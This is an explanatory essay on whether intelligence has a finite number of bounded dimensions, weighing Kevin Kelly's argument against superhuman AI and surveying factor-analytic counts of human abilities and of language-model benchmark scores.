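# How many dimensions intelligence has, and whether limits on each still leave room for minds far more capable than ours

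## The argument from finite dimensions and the four questions inside it

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether intelligence is one ability or many. The answer bears on how far a mind could surpass a human one. One argument holds that intelligence consists of a limited number of abilities, each with a maximum, so no mind could be vastly smarter than a person. Each of these abilities is a *dimension* of intelligence, meaning that two minds can differ on it while matching on the others. For example, two people with equally large vocabularies may differ in how well they can picture an object from behind, so vocabulary and mental rotation are two dimensions.

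### Kelly's fourth claim

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a version of this argument in April 2017, in an essay published in *Wired* as *The AI Cargo Cult* and on his blog, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued against the expectation that computers will soon become so much smarter than people that they take every job and resource and drive humanity extinct. Kelly found five assumptions behind that expectation and answered each with a "heresy". The fourth heresy is that "dimensions of intelligence are not infinite".

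Kelly's other four claims matter less here. He holds that intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and that every mind, including the human mind, trades some strengths for others. He also holds that cost will constrain any attempt to reproduce human thinking in silicon, and that thinking alone does not solve problems. Some researchers still share his opposition to a single scale. In *Complementary Intelligence*, the computer scientist Togelius (2026) calls talk of one-dimensional intelligence "actively harmful", and in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI systems to mix superhuman and subhuman abilities.

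Kelly supports the fourth claim by analogy with physics. He writes that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, as is every other physical attribute except perhaps the number line, so "it stands to reason that reason itself is finite". He says people tend to place the limit of intelligence far above themselves, as they place themselves far above an ant, and he asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" He suggests that humans might already be at the maximum, or a short distance below it.

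Kelly's analogy is weaker than the conclusion he draws from it. Cosmologists know that the observable part of space is finite, but not whether all of space is. It is also not obvious that reasoning ability is the same sort of quantity as temperature. A stronger argument for finite limits starts from the hardware that does the reasoning. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) cites the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a given volume can hold with a given amount of energy. Any brain or computer of fixed size therefore has a finite memory, whether or not Kelly's induction holds.

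Kelly's heading can mean that intelligence has a finite number of dimensions or that each dimension has a maximum, and he moves between the two readings. Most of what he writes under the heading supports the second. He denies that intelligence has "an infinite scale", and he says that "each dimension of cognition and computation has a limit". He also says there may be hundreds of dimensions, and he lists many possible minds, including a slow mind with vast storage, a hive of very smart minds and a mind that can create a greater one.

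Neither statement implies the other. A list of three abilities could include one that grows without limit, and an endless list could consist entirely of abilities that have a maximum. For example, if there were infinitely many different games and each had a perfect way to play, a mind could keep improving forever by learning new games.

Even if both statements are true, the space of possible minds is very large. If there are only a hundred dimensions, the low end of Kelly's "hundreds", and each has only ten distinguishable levels, there are 10<sup>100</sup> different profiles, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Kelly welcomes this variety. He ends his essay with a "galaxy of finite intelligences" that exceed human thinking in many dimensions, and admits that he could be wrong and that intelligence might turn out to be "infinite in all directions". He doesn't go as far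 as concluding that nothing could be much smarter than a human, although readers can easily draw that conclusion from his question about the limit.

### Four questions

To reach that stronger conclusion, a person would have to settle four separate matters:

1. How many independent dimensions does intelligence have?
2. Does the list of dimensions end, and does each dimension have a maximum?
3. Where do humans stand relative to those maxima?
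4. How does a difference on bounded dimensions turn into a difference in results?

Kelly's physical analogy addresses only whether maxima exist. The stronger conclusion also requires that humans are close to the maxima on the abilities that matter, and that a small lead in ability produces only a small lead in what a mind gets done. Someone could agree with Kelly about finite limits and still reject either of these claims.

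**Number.** Two abilities are independent if knowing a mind's level on one tells you nothing about its level on the other. Height and weight are two dimensions of the human body, since people of the same height differ in weight, but they are not independent, because tall people tend to be heavier. A long list of dimensions may therefore contain few independent ones. Kelly counts dimensions in the looser sense. In The Technium's *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (2025), he puts the number of basic cognitive elements at "dozens of them, or hundreds" and prints a trial table of 49. The table is not a measurement. He drew it up with the help of ChatGPT, suspects that many of the 49 are less distinct than they look there, and expects that it omits many others. By February 2026, in The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition*, he was working with three broad classes: reasoning from knowledge, a sense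 of the physical world, and continuous learning. These figures are compatible, because the count depends heavily on how finely one divides cognition.

**Bounds.** The *limit* on an ability is the best performance that any possible system could reach. It is easy to confuse with a *test ceiling*, the highest score that a particular test can record. A bright ten-year-old and a lexicographer may both reach the ceiling of a spelling quiz of twenty common words, though the lexicographer can spell thousands of words that the child cannot. A perfect score is evidence about the limit only if the test contains the hardest tasks that the ability covers.

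**Human position.** *Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance and the limit. It can differ between abilities, so "are humans near the limit?" may have no single answer. A careful adult already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, so the headroom there is zero, but we can't infer from this how much headroom there is in designing a drug.

**Results.** A *capability gap* is a difference in what two minds achieve, rather than in their test scores. How much a difference in ability affects results depends on how hard the task is. For example, if two high jumpers' best heights differ by three centimetres, both can clear a low bar, but only the better jumper can clear a bar set between those heights.

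Even people who agree that machines have pulled ahead disagree about this last question. In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (Noahpinion, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that humans have built machines smarter than themselves, yet live much as they did before. One explanation he reports is that bad governance and other frictions hold back the effects, in which case the gap in ability is still large. A more radical one is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Neither explanation requires that anyone has reached a limit.

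All four questions share a problem of measurement. Finishing places in a race form an *ordinal scale*, which gives the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. The winner could have won by a hundredth of a second or by a minute, and we can't infer that the runner in fourth place was half as fast as the runner in second. Times in seconds form a *ratio scale*, which has a true zero, so twenty seconds is twice as long as ten.

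Much of the language in this debate assumes a ratio scale for intelligence, which nobody has. Kelly denies that AIs are getting "twice as smart every 3 years", but he also reports that the experts he asked agreed that there are no metrics for intelligence. If they are right, no observation could show whether intelligence is doubling. His suggestion that the limit may be only "a short distance" above us has the same problem, as does the opposing belief that it is far above us, because even if we can rank minds, we can't tell from the ranking how much room is left.

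One way around the problem is to ask about performance instead of placing intelligence on a scale. Müller and Bostrom (2016) did this in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI researchers and philosophers conducted in 2012 and 2013. They thought it unclear whether intelligence can be "compared as 'more' or 'less' as a single dimension", so they asked first about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then about machines that would greatly surpass every human in most professions. Respondents could answer without first agreeing on a unit of intelligence. Of about 550 people invited, 170 replied. Their median estimate was a 75% chance that machines of the second kind would exist within thirty years of the first. These opinions are old, and they are not evidence about where any limit lies.

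### Why a finite limit need not be a near one

The fastest human sprinters reach about 12 metres per second. Relativity makes running speed finite, but the limit it sets, the speed of light, is about 300 million metres per second, some 25 million times the human record. A cheetah runs at roughly 30 metres per second, which is more than twice as fast as any person but only about a ten-millionth of the speed of light.

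Muscle, bone and the grip of a foot on the ground limit animals on legs to speeds far below that of light. To find that limit, one has to study muscle, bone and feet; knowing that speed is finite isn't enough. The same goes for minds. The Bekenstein bound shows that a brain-sized object can't store infinitely much information, but that leaves open whether the best possible thinker of that size would be slightly better than a human or a billion times better.

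Some bounds are close. Nobody can add up a column of figures with more than 100% accuracy, and a careful bookkeeper gets close to that. Kelly's example of temperature has a near bound and a distant one. A room at 20 °C is 293 degrees above absolute zero, while the temperature at which known physics no longer applies is around 10<sup>32</sup> degrees. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used heat to make the point before Kelly's essay appeared. In *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry last updated in June 2016, he wrote that a supernova is not infinitely hot, but that it would be a mistake to walk into one in an ordinary flame-retardant suit.

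A little probability theory makes the point exact. Let $N$ be the hypothesis that the limit on some ability lies just above the best humans, and $F$ the hypothesis that it lies a million times higher. Both say that the limit is finite, so both give the discovery of a finite limit a probability of 1. Bayes' rule then yields

$$\frac{P(N \mid \text{finite})}{P(F \mid \text{finite})} = \frac{P(\text{finite} \mid N)}{P(\text{finite} \mid F)} \times \frac{P(N)}{P(F)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(F)}.$$

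Learning that an ability has a limit rules out infinite headroom, but it doesn't change the odds of a near limit relative to a far one. It therefore gives no reason to think that humans are close to the top or close to the bottom.

Kelly asks what shows that the limit is not us, and his own essay contains an answer for at least some dimensions. He writes that a squirrel can remember the location of several thousand acorns for years, that a calculator is "a genius in math", and that a search engine can memorise every word on six billion web pages. If these are dimensions of intelligence, as he says they are, then something else already exceeds humans on them. In *Three Modes of Cognition* he adds that the book knowledge of language models "greatly exceeds the capabilities of humans", though he finds that they lack a reliable sense of the physical world and the ability to keep learning. It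 remains an open question how many dimensions are like memory for acorns, where humans are already surpassed, and how many are like tic-tac-toe, where humans can already play perfectly.

### What superintelligence requires

Kelly says the belief in an infinite scale lies "at the core of the notion of a superhuman intelligence". The neuroscientist Erik Hoel takes up Kelly's case in The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch*. He calls the rival picture "deistic". It puts rocks at one end of a single line and a god-like AI at the other, and assumes that omniscience, or something humans could not tell from it, is possible. Some enthusiasts may well think this way, but the standard definition of superintelligence does not require it.

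That definition comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Müller and Bostrom quote it, a *superintelligence* is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His 1998 paper compared it with "the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Both versions measure the superintelligence against people, and neither mentions infinity or requires the system to reach the limit on anything. The 1998 paper also uses the Bekenstein bound and the speed of light to argue that computing power cannot keep growing exponentially forever, so Bostrom evidently saw no conflict between superintelligence and physical limits.

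*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, notes that superintelligence could exist even if all five heresies were true, since it "only needs to outperform us".

The word "only" makes this sound slightly too easy. Bostrom's definition requires a system to greatly outperform humans in nearly every domain that matters. If humans were close to the limit in most of those domains, no possible system could meet the definition, however many dimensions there were. Yudkowsky's version is more lenient. It requires a system to be, in every domain, either far better than all humans or at least optimal, so perfect play at tic-tac-toe qualifies even though it cannot beat a careful child. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows for only a few such domains.

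## Counting the dimensions of human ability

Since 1904, psychologists have put the number of abilities that make up human intelligence at anything from one to 180. Most of these counts come from *factor analysis*, a statistical method that uses the correlations among many people's scores on many tests to infer a smaller number of underlying dimensions, called *factors*. The counts differ because researchers have used different tests and because the method leaves several choices to them.

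### How factor analysis works

Suppose a researcher gives a thousand people two verbal tests, vocabulary and reading comprehension, and two spatial tests, mental rotation and paper folding. (In paper folding, people predict where the holes will be after someone punches a folded sheet and opens it out.) The researcher then computes the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores line up perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that a person's score on one is no guide to whether they will be above or below average on the other. The numbers here are invented:

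| | Vocabulary | Comprehension | Rotation | Folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Comprehension | 0.61 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Rotation | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Folding | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 1 |

All six correlations are positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The two strongest correlations are between the two verbal tests and between the two spatial tests.

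The next step is to look for the smallest set of factors that reproduces the table. The simplest proposal is a single factor that affects all four tests. Each test has a *loading* on the factor, which is the correlation between the test and the factor. If nothing else connects two tests, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

$$r_{ij} = a_i a_j.$$

The researcher can check whether one factor explains all the correlations. If it does, $r_{12}r_{34}$ must equal $r_{13}r_{24}$, because both are the product of all four loadings. In the table they are 0.61 × 0.61 = 0.37 and 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13, so one factor isn't enough. The British psychologist Charles Spearman relied on this comparison, as Tredoux (2025) explains in *A Gaggle of Gs*, a history of Spearman's long dispute with the psychologist Godfrey Thomson.

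Adding a verbal factor and a spatial factor fixes the poor fit. If every test has a loading of 0.6 on the general factor and 0.5 on the narrower factor for its own kind of test, vocabulary and comprehension correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.61. Vocabulary and rotation share only the general factor, so they correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in test scores (the variance) that a factor accounts for, so the general factor accounts for 36% of the variance in each test and the narrower factor for 25%. The remaining 39% is specific to the individual test or is measurement error.

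The researcher could also drop the general factor and keep only the verbal and spatial factors, with a correlation of 0.59 between them. If each test has a loading of 0.78 on its own factor, the same six correlations result. We can't tell from the table whether there are two correlated dimensions or three uncorrelated ones.

Either way, verbal and spatial ability are not independent. In this example, vocabulary scores account for about 13% of the variance in mental rotation (the square of 0.36).

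### From one factor to 180

Spearman's first evidence came from English schools, where he compared children's examination results and other people's ratings of their cleverness with their ability to tell apart musical pitches, shades of grey and weights. In a village school the average correlation between the ratings and the sensory tests was only 0.38. Spearman argued that crude measurement had hidden most of the true relationship, and after correcting for it he arrived at a correlation of about 1. He concluded that one general function, which he later called *g*, lay behind all of these abilities. The evidence for this claim was weak, because the groups contained only a few dozen children and most of the final correlation came from the correction. Even Spearman found an exception, since marks in Latin and French showed overlaps within each language that the general function could not explain.

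The American psychologist Louis Thurstone used a much wider set of tests. In 1938 he published results from 56 tests taken by 240 university students, and he described seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. At first he saw no need for a general factor. But when he and Thelma Thurstone tested schoolchildren, who vary more than university students do, the primary abilities correlated with one another. A general factor could account for those correlations, as it can for the correlation of 0.59 in the invented example. Spearman and Thurstone had largely been describing the same pattern at different levels.

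J. P. Guilford reached a far higher number by multiplying categories, and evidence for the resulting abilities had to be found afterward. He classified mental tasks by the operation they require, the kind of content they involve and the form of the result. Five operations, four kinds of content and six kinds of result gave 120 abilities. He later divided one kind of content in two, which raised the total to 150, and then one of the operations, which raised it to 180.

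Factor analysis allows a researcher to *rotate* a solution, which means to redescribe the same correlations with a different set of factors, as a surveyor can describe the same field using north and east or using two diagonals. Guilford's group rotated its results towards the abilities that his scheme predicted. In 1973 John Horn and John Knapp assigned tests to made-up abilities at random, applied the same procedure to Guilford's data, and obtained about as good a fit as Guilford had. Guilford's fit was therefore not evidence for his scheme. He also treated his abilities as independent, which was hard to reconcile with the positive correlations between most of the tests.

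Howard Gardner based his list on brain injuries, prodigies and other evidence rather than factor analysis. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he argued for seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising plants, animals and other natural kinds. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested the theory by giving 200 adults two tests for each of the eight. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all had substantial loadings on one general factor, *g*, which would be surprising if the intelligences were separate. The tests of bodily skill had much lower loadings. Gardner objected that short tests of this kind draw on language and logic whatever they are supposed to measure. He may be right about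 some of them, but nobody has produced a set of tests showing that his intelligences are as separate as he described. Bodily skill is more plausibly largely separate from *g*, and if so, the remaining disagreement is about whether to call it intelligence.

### The current list

Most psychologists who study test scores now start from John Carroll's 1993 book *Human Cognitive Abilities*, which reanalysed more than 460 existing datasets with the same methods. Carroll arranged the results in three levels, with *g* at the top. Below it are eight broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and visual perception, and below those are more than 70 narrow abilities, by the count in *Giftedness*, a 2026 review. Horn compared the achievement to Mendeleev's periodic table. Kelly drew up a periodic table of cognition much later.

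Raymond Cattell and Horn had reached a similar list of broad abilities by extending Cattell's distinction between fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge, which people acquire through education and culture. The combined scheme is called the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. McGrew (2023) recounts in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* that the test author Richard Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll in 1999 to accept a common label, for the convenience of people designing two intelligence tests. McGrew, who worked with both men, writes that the label soon annoyed them because it suggested an agreement they had never reached.

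Horn and Carroll disagreed about whether *g*, or general ability, is real. Horn thought it was a statistical abstraction that corresponds to no real ability in the brain. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently a person processes information, but he also wrote that it could turn out to be "merely a mathematical artifact". Because the question was never settled, McGrew proposes speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

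The model's most recent full revision dates from 2018, when Joel Schneider and McGrew split long-term storage and retrieval into two broad abilities, one for how efficiently a person learns and retains new material and one for how fluently they recall what they know. They also added emotional intelligence as a broad ability. Papers differ on how many broad abilities this same model contains. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes a version with 17, three of them unconfirmed (including tactile processing), and reports that leading experts think there may be as many as 20. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (2025) gives the typical number as about eight, with more than 80 narrow abilities beneath them. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication*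 gives nine broad abilities and over 100 narrow ones.

Critics have also questioned the evidence for CHC theory. Much of the early support came from the Woodcock-Johnson tests, an American series whose developers, including McGrew, used the theory to design the tests and then used the scores to check the theory. McGrew accepts the criticism for the early years but considers it "now moot". The best support for his view is that *Beyond individual intelligence tests* (Caemmerer, Keith and Reynolds, 2020) analysed six intelligence batteries from several publishers together, using data from nearly 4,000 people aged 6 to 18. McGrew reports that the CHC classification held for all but one of the 66 tests. This is good evidence that the groupings don't depend on one publisher's tests, though most of the batteries' developers knew the theory and will have written tests with it in mind.

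The fifth edition of the Woodcock-Johnson renewed a dispute in 2025 over how much the broad abilities matter. Gary Canivez, Stefan Dombrowski and their colleagues have argued for years that after accounting for *g*, too little variance remains for psychologists to interpret the broad scores with confidence, so they would rely mainly on the general score. Supporters of the new edition, which has 60 tests and a separate score for retrieval fluency, answer that this result depends on the statistical model, and that the broad abilities change differently with age and relate differently to school subjects. Both points have some force. The worked example shows that how we divide variance between a general factor and narrower ones is partly a choice of description, but a difference in how two abilities age remains however we divide the variance.

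### Why there is no single correct count

A factor can appear only if the researcher includes tests that draw on it. The invented example would have no spatial factor without the rotation and folding tests, and it might have a musical one if two rhythm tests were added. The choice of tests also affects *g*. The general score in the fourth edition of the Woodcock-Johnson included a number-series test, but the fifth edition's does not, so a person who is unusually good with numbers may get a lower general score on the newer edition even if their abilities haven't changed.

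The number of tests also limits how many factors an analysis can find. Four tests give four scores per person, which four factors can always describe completely, so no analysis of them could require a fifth. In practice, researchers want at least two or three tests for each factor, because with only one they can't distinguish a shared ability from the peculiarities of that test. A battery of 60 tests can therefore support perhaps 20 or 30 factors, even if people had 500 distinct abilities.

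Researchers must also decide when to stop adding factors, since each new one nearly always improves the fit a little. One common rule keeps only the factors that capture more variance than a single test contributes. Each of the four invented tests contributes one unit of variance, and the strongest factor captures 2.33 of the 4 units, or 58%. The next factor, which separates verbal from spatial performance, captures 0.89, and the last two capture 0.39 each. A researcher could therefore use the same six correlations to defend one factor under this rule, two under a slightly more lenient rule, or three under the solution with a general factor and two narrower ones.

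The number of abilities also depends on the level of detail at which one counts. In the version of the CHC model that *Intelligence across humans and machines* sets out, fluid reasoning consists of induction, sequential reasoning and quantitative reasoning, so it can count as one ability or three. Schneider and McGrew increased the number of broad abilities by one when they split long-term storage and retrieval in two, without any change in how human memory works.

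Factors still aren't arbitrary. In one sample after another, vocabulary tests cluster with reading tests, and rotation tests cluster with other spatial tests. These clusters are robust, but their total number is not, so factor analysis can't support an argument that depends on human intelligence having exactly eight dimensions, or exactly 17.

### Why all the tests correlate

Positive correlations between mental tests, known as the *positive manifold*, are among the most reliable findings in psychology. The psychologist Patrick Kyllonen notes in a survey of ability models for the OECD that all of the competing models accept them. The general factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. Psychologists disagree about the cause, and the number of dimensions depends on the answer. *g* may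 be a single property of the brain that drives much of the difference between people, or it may be a by-product of many separate processes, summarized in one number.

**A common cause.** Spearman thought *g* was a sort of mental energy that people have in different amounts and can apply to any task. Later researchers have proposed mental speed or working memory instead, as *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes. On each of these accounts, people do well on many different tests because they have more of the one thing that all the tests need. This explanation is simple and fits the correlations well, but the fit can't confirm it because other explanations produce the same correlations.

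**Overlapping processes.** Thomson devised the earliest of these alternatives in 1916. He imagined the mind as a large stock of simple elements, or *bonds*, which might be inherited features, pieces of knowledge or small habits of thought. Each test draws on some of these bonds, and two tests correlate because they happen to share some.

Suppose there are 1,000 bonds, that people vary on each one independently, and that each test draws on 360 bonds at random. Two such tests will share about 360 × 0.36 = 130 bonds. If every bond contributes equally, the correlation between the tests is the shared fraction, 130/360 = 0.36. Now let the two verbal tests share 220 bonds, and the two spatial tests do the same. Each of these pairs then correlates at 220/360 = 0.61. This is the whole of the invented table, and it contains no general ability at all. In general, if two tests draw at random on fractions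 $p$ and $q$ of the bonds, their expected correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{pq} = \sqrt{p}\,\sqrt{q},$$

which has the same form as Spearman's product of two loadings. With $p = 0.36$ the loading is 0.6, the same value as before. A factor analyst would find *g* in these data, and the *g* would be a summary of 1,000 independent parts.

Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, argues that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to explain away. On this view, each bond is a small piece of general ability because it can in principle contribute to any test. Tredoux adds that Thomson never explained how a mind would divide a task into bond-sized parts and recombine the answers, though Thomson didn't claim to be describing the brain and left readers to decide what a bond was. These objections count against Thomson's statement that chance alone produces the correlations, but they don't help to count dimensions.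 If Thomson's theory is Spearman's in other terms, as Tredoux says, the same correlations are compatible with one underlying quantity or with a thousand.

The idea that overlap causes the correlations is also hard to test. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, if the idea is right, the correlations should disappear between tests that each measure only one attribute. But such tests seem to be impossible to construct. Even a vocabulary test requires a person to read the question, pay attention and remember the instructions.

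**Process overlap.** In 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revised Thomson's idea into *process overlap theory*, in which some mental processes are involved far more often than others. Executive processes, such as holding information in mind and controlling attention, play a part in almost every difficult test, while the processes for handling words or shapes play a part in only some. A person with weak executive processes will therefore do badly on many kinds of test, even if their specific skills are good. This explains why all the tests correlate and why verbal tests correlate especially well with each other. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* favours the theory because it is simpler and would make testing more equitable, though only its simplicity is a reason to believe it.

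**Mutual reinforcement.** Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out separate and help each other to grow. A child with a good vocabulary can follow explanations of logical problems, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. They called this *mutualism*. In a simple version with two abilities, each one ends up at the level it would have reached alone, plus some help from the other:

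$$x_1 = K_1 + m x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + m x_1.$$

Here $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the levels that the abilities would have reached alone, and $m$ is the strength of the help. Suppose that $K_1$ and $K_2$ vary equally across people and are uncorrelated. Solving the equations shows that the final abilities still correlate at $2m/(1+m^2)$. If $m$ is 0.2, the correlation is 0.38, close to the 0.36 between the verbal and spatial tests in the table. In this model, no general ability exists at the start of life, and *g* emerges as people grow up.

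Mutualism predicts how abilities change over time, so researchers can test it in a way that they can't test Thomson's bonds. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* did so with 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart on average. People who began with higher scores in either vocabulary or reasoning improved more in the other. A model in which each ability influences the other's growth fitted the data better than a model with a developing *g*. It also fitted better than a model based on *investment theory*, in which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge but gain no reasoning ability in return.

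The result favours mutualism, but the study measured only two abilities on two occasions, and it started at an age when most of the correlation between abilities already exists. It was also observational, so a third influence, such as schooling, could have affected both kinds of gain. More than one explanation could also be true. People could differ in some general property of the brain, use overlapping processes on different tests, and improve in one ability partly because they improved in another.

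Every account of *g* except the common cause makes it resemble a consumer price index. It can be useful to know that the index rose by 3%, even if no single price rose by that amount. Likewise, *g* can predict school results and job performance even if it corresponds to nothing in particular inside anyone's head. A general factor is therefore poor evidence that intelligence is one-dimensional at the level of its parts, though it is better evidence that people's strengths tend to go together.

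### Abilities that produce no factor

Factor analysis works only on differences between people. If everyone gets the same score on a test, the scores have no variance, so they can't correlate with anything, and the ability behind them can't show up as a factor. For example, nearly every adult understands that a cup still exists when it is hidden behind a screen. A test of this would produce perfect scores and no factor, even though a person without that understanding would struggle with everyday tasks.

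Abilities that all humans lack disappear in the same way. Nobody can multiply two 20-digit numbers in their head in a second, so everyone would score zero on a test of it, and the ability would not appear on Thurstone's list or in any version of the CHC model. A test of the memory for acorns that Kelly attributes to squirrels would probably have a similar result.

The names of factors sound like names for parts of the mind, so it is easy to forget that factors describe differences between people. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* points out that advocates of general intelligence interpret *g*, a statistic derived from comparing people, as something that operates within each person. A thousand clones with identical abilities could each have an excellent memory and reason brilliantly, but a factor analysis of their scores would find no memory factor, reasoning factor or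 *g*.

The eight or 17 broad abilities are therefore dimensions on which members of one species measurably differ. Humans share most of their genes and the same general brain plan, so it would be surprising if their differences covered every way minds can vary. The small number of dimensions found in humans is compatible with a very large number of possible abilities, so it does little to support the argument from finite dimensions. If the sample also included calculators of various designs, scores on a test of 20-digit multiplication would no longer all be zero, and a few more such tests could let the analysis find a factor that no study of humans alone would reveal.

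## Counting the dimensions of machine ability

Since 2023 researchers have applied factor analysis to AI, using models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as several thousand exam questions or a few hundred programming problems. Nearly all the models in these studies are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. As with people, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Researchers have counted between one and eight dimensions behind the scores.

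### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The fit was poor with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples grouped the tasks in much the same way. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), which would be hard to explain if every score depended on a single ability.

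Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had far more data. They took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, removed near-copies, and ended up with 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They had expected four narrower factors from the CHC model but found only one, which combined reading with specialised knowledge.

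The tests may be part of the reason. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, and three sets of exam questions, on law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous facts, correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly the same test. Models also don't get tired or nervous, which makes their scores more consistent than people's and raises the correlations.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analyzed 77 models from 21 families, where the models in a family differ mainly in size. They used principal components, which are similar to factors. The largest *component* is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance. On eight benchmarks it captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the three largest components together captured about 97%. Within each family, a model's score on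 the largest component rose steadily with the logarithm of its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Newer models give similar results. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026. It had enough scores to analyse 421 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting, and 96 of these had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks included science questions, coding and tasks imitating paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and the largest component captured 79% of the variance. In a standard check, only that component was larger than random numbers would produce.

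Zhu also tested how well a model's other scores predict its score on a benchmark left out of the analysis. For the four benchmarks of professional work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained slightly more, 81%. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the average did better than the factors, although those methods were less accurate overall. By the usual rule these models differ along one dimension, but a single number seems to leave out a little useful information.

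Other recent counts depend on the tests and the rule for when to stop adding factors, as they do with people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) keeps one factor from 156 models and 10 benchmarks, which explains 75% of the variance. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, and up to three components exceed chance. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), Maimon, Cohen and colleagues keep eight factors from 60 models. Their more lenient rule and 44 tasks left room for more factors, and they don't claim that eight is the correct number.

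A dominant factor can appear even within a narrow field. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six domains of creative work, and one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. The factor persisted when the study controlled for scores on a test of reasoning by analogy, so it was probably not just reasoning ability.

### One number for every model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models released years apart have rarely taken the same benchmarks, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. The index gets around this by estimating the capability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that the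 score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, a model with a capability of 2 scores 50%. Raising its capability to 2.5, 3 and 3.5 raises the score to 73%, 88% and 95%, so equal steps in capability add less to the score as it approaches 100%.

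Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the curve explained 81% of the variance on average, which is some evidence that machine ability has one dimension. The existence of the index is not evidence of this, because they assumed a single capability number for simplicity and say that capability isn't really one number. Some of the curve's errors also varied by model family. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

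Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in scores that the largest component leaves unexplained. That component captured only about half the variance, perhaps because Epoch's benchmarks were more varied than those in other studies. The next component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer or doing simulated office work but relatively poor at understanding video and solving very hard mathematics problems. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Claude. The bottom five were all OpenAI models.

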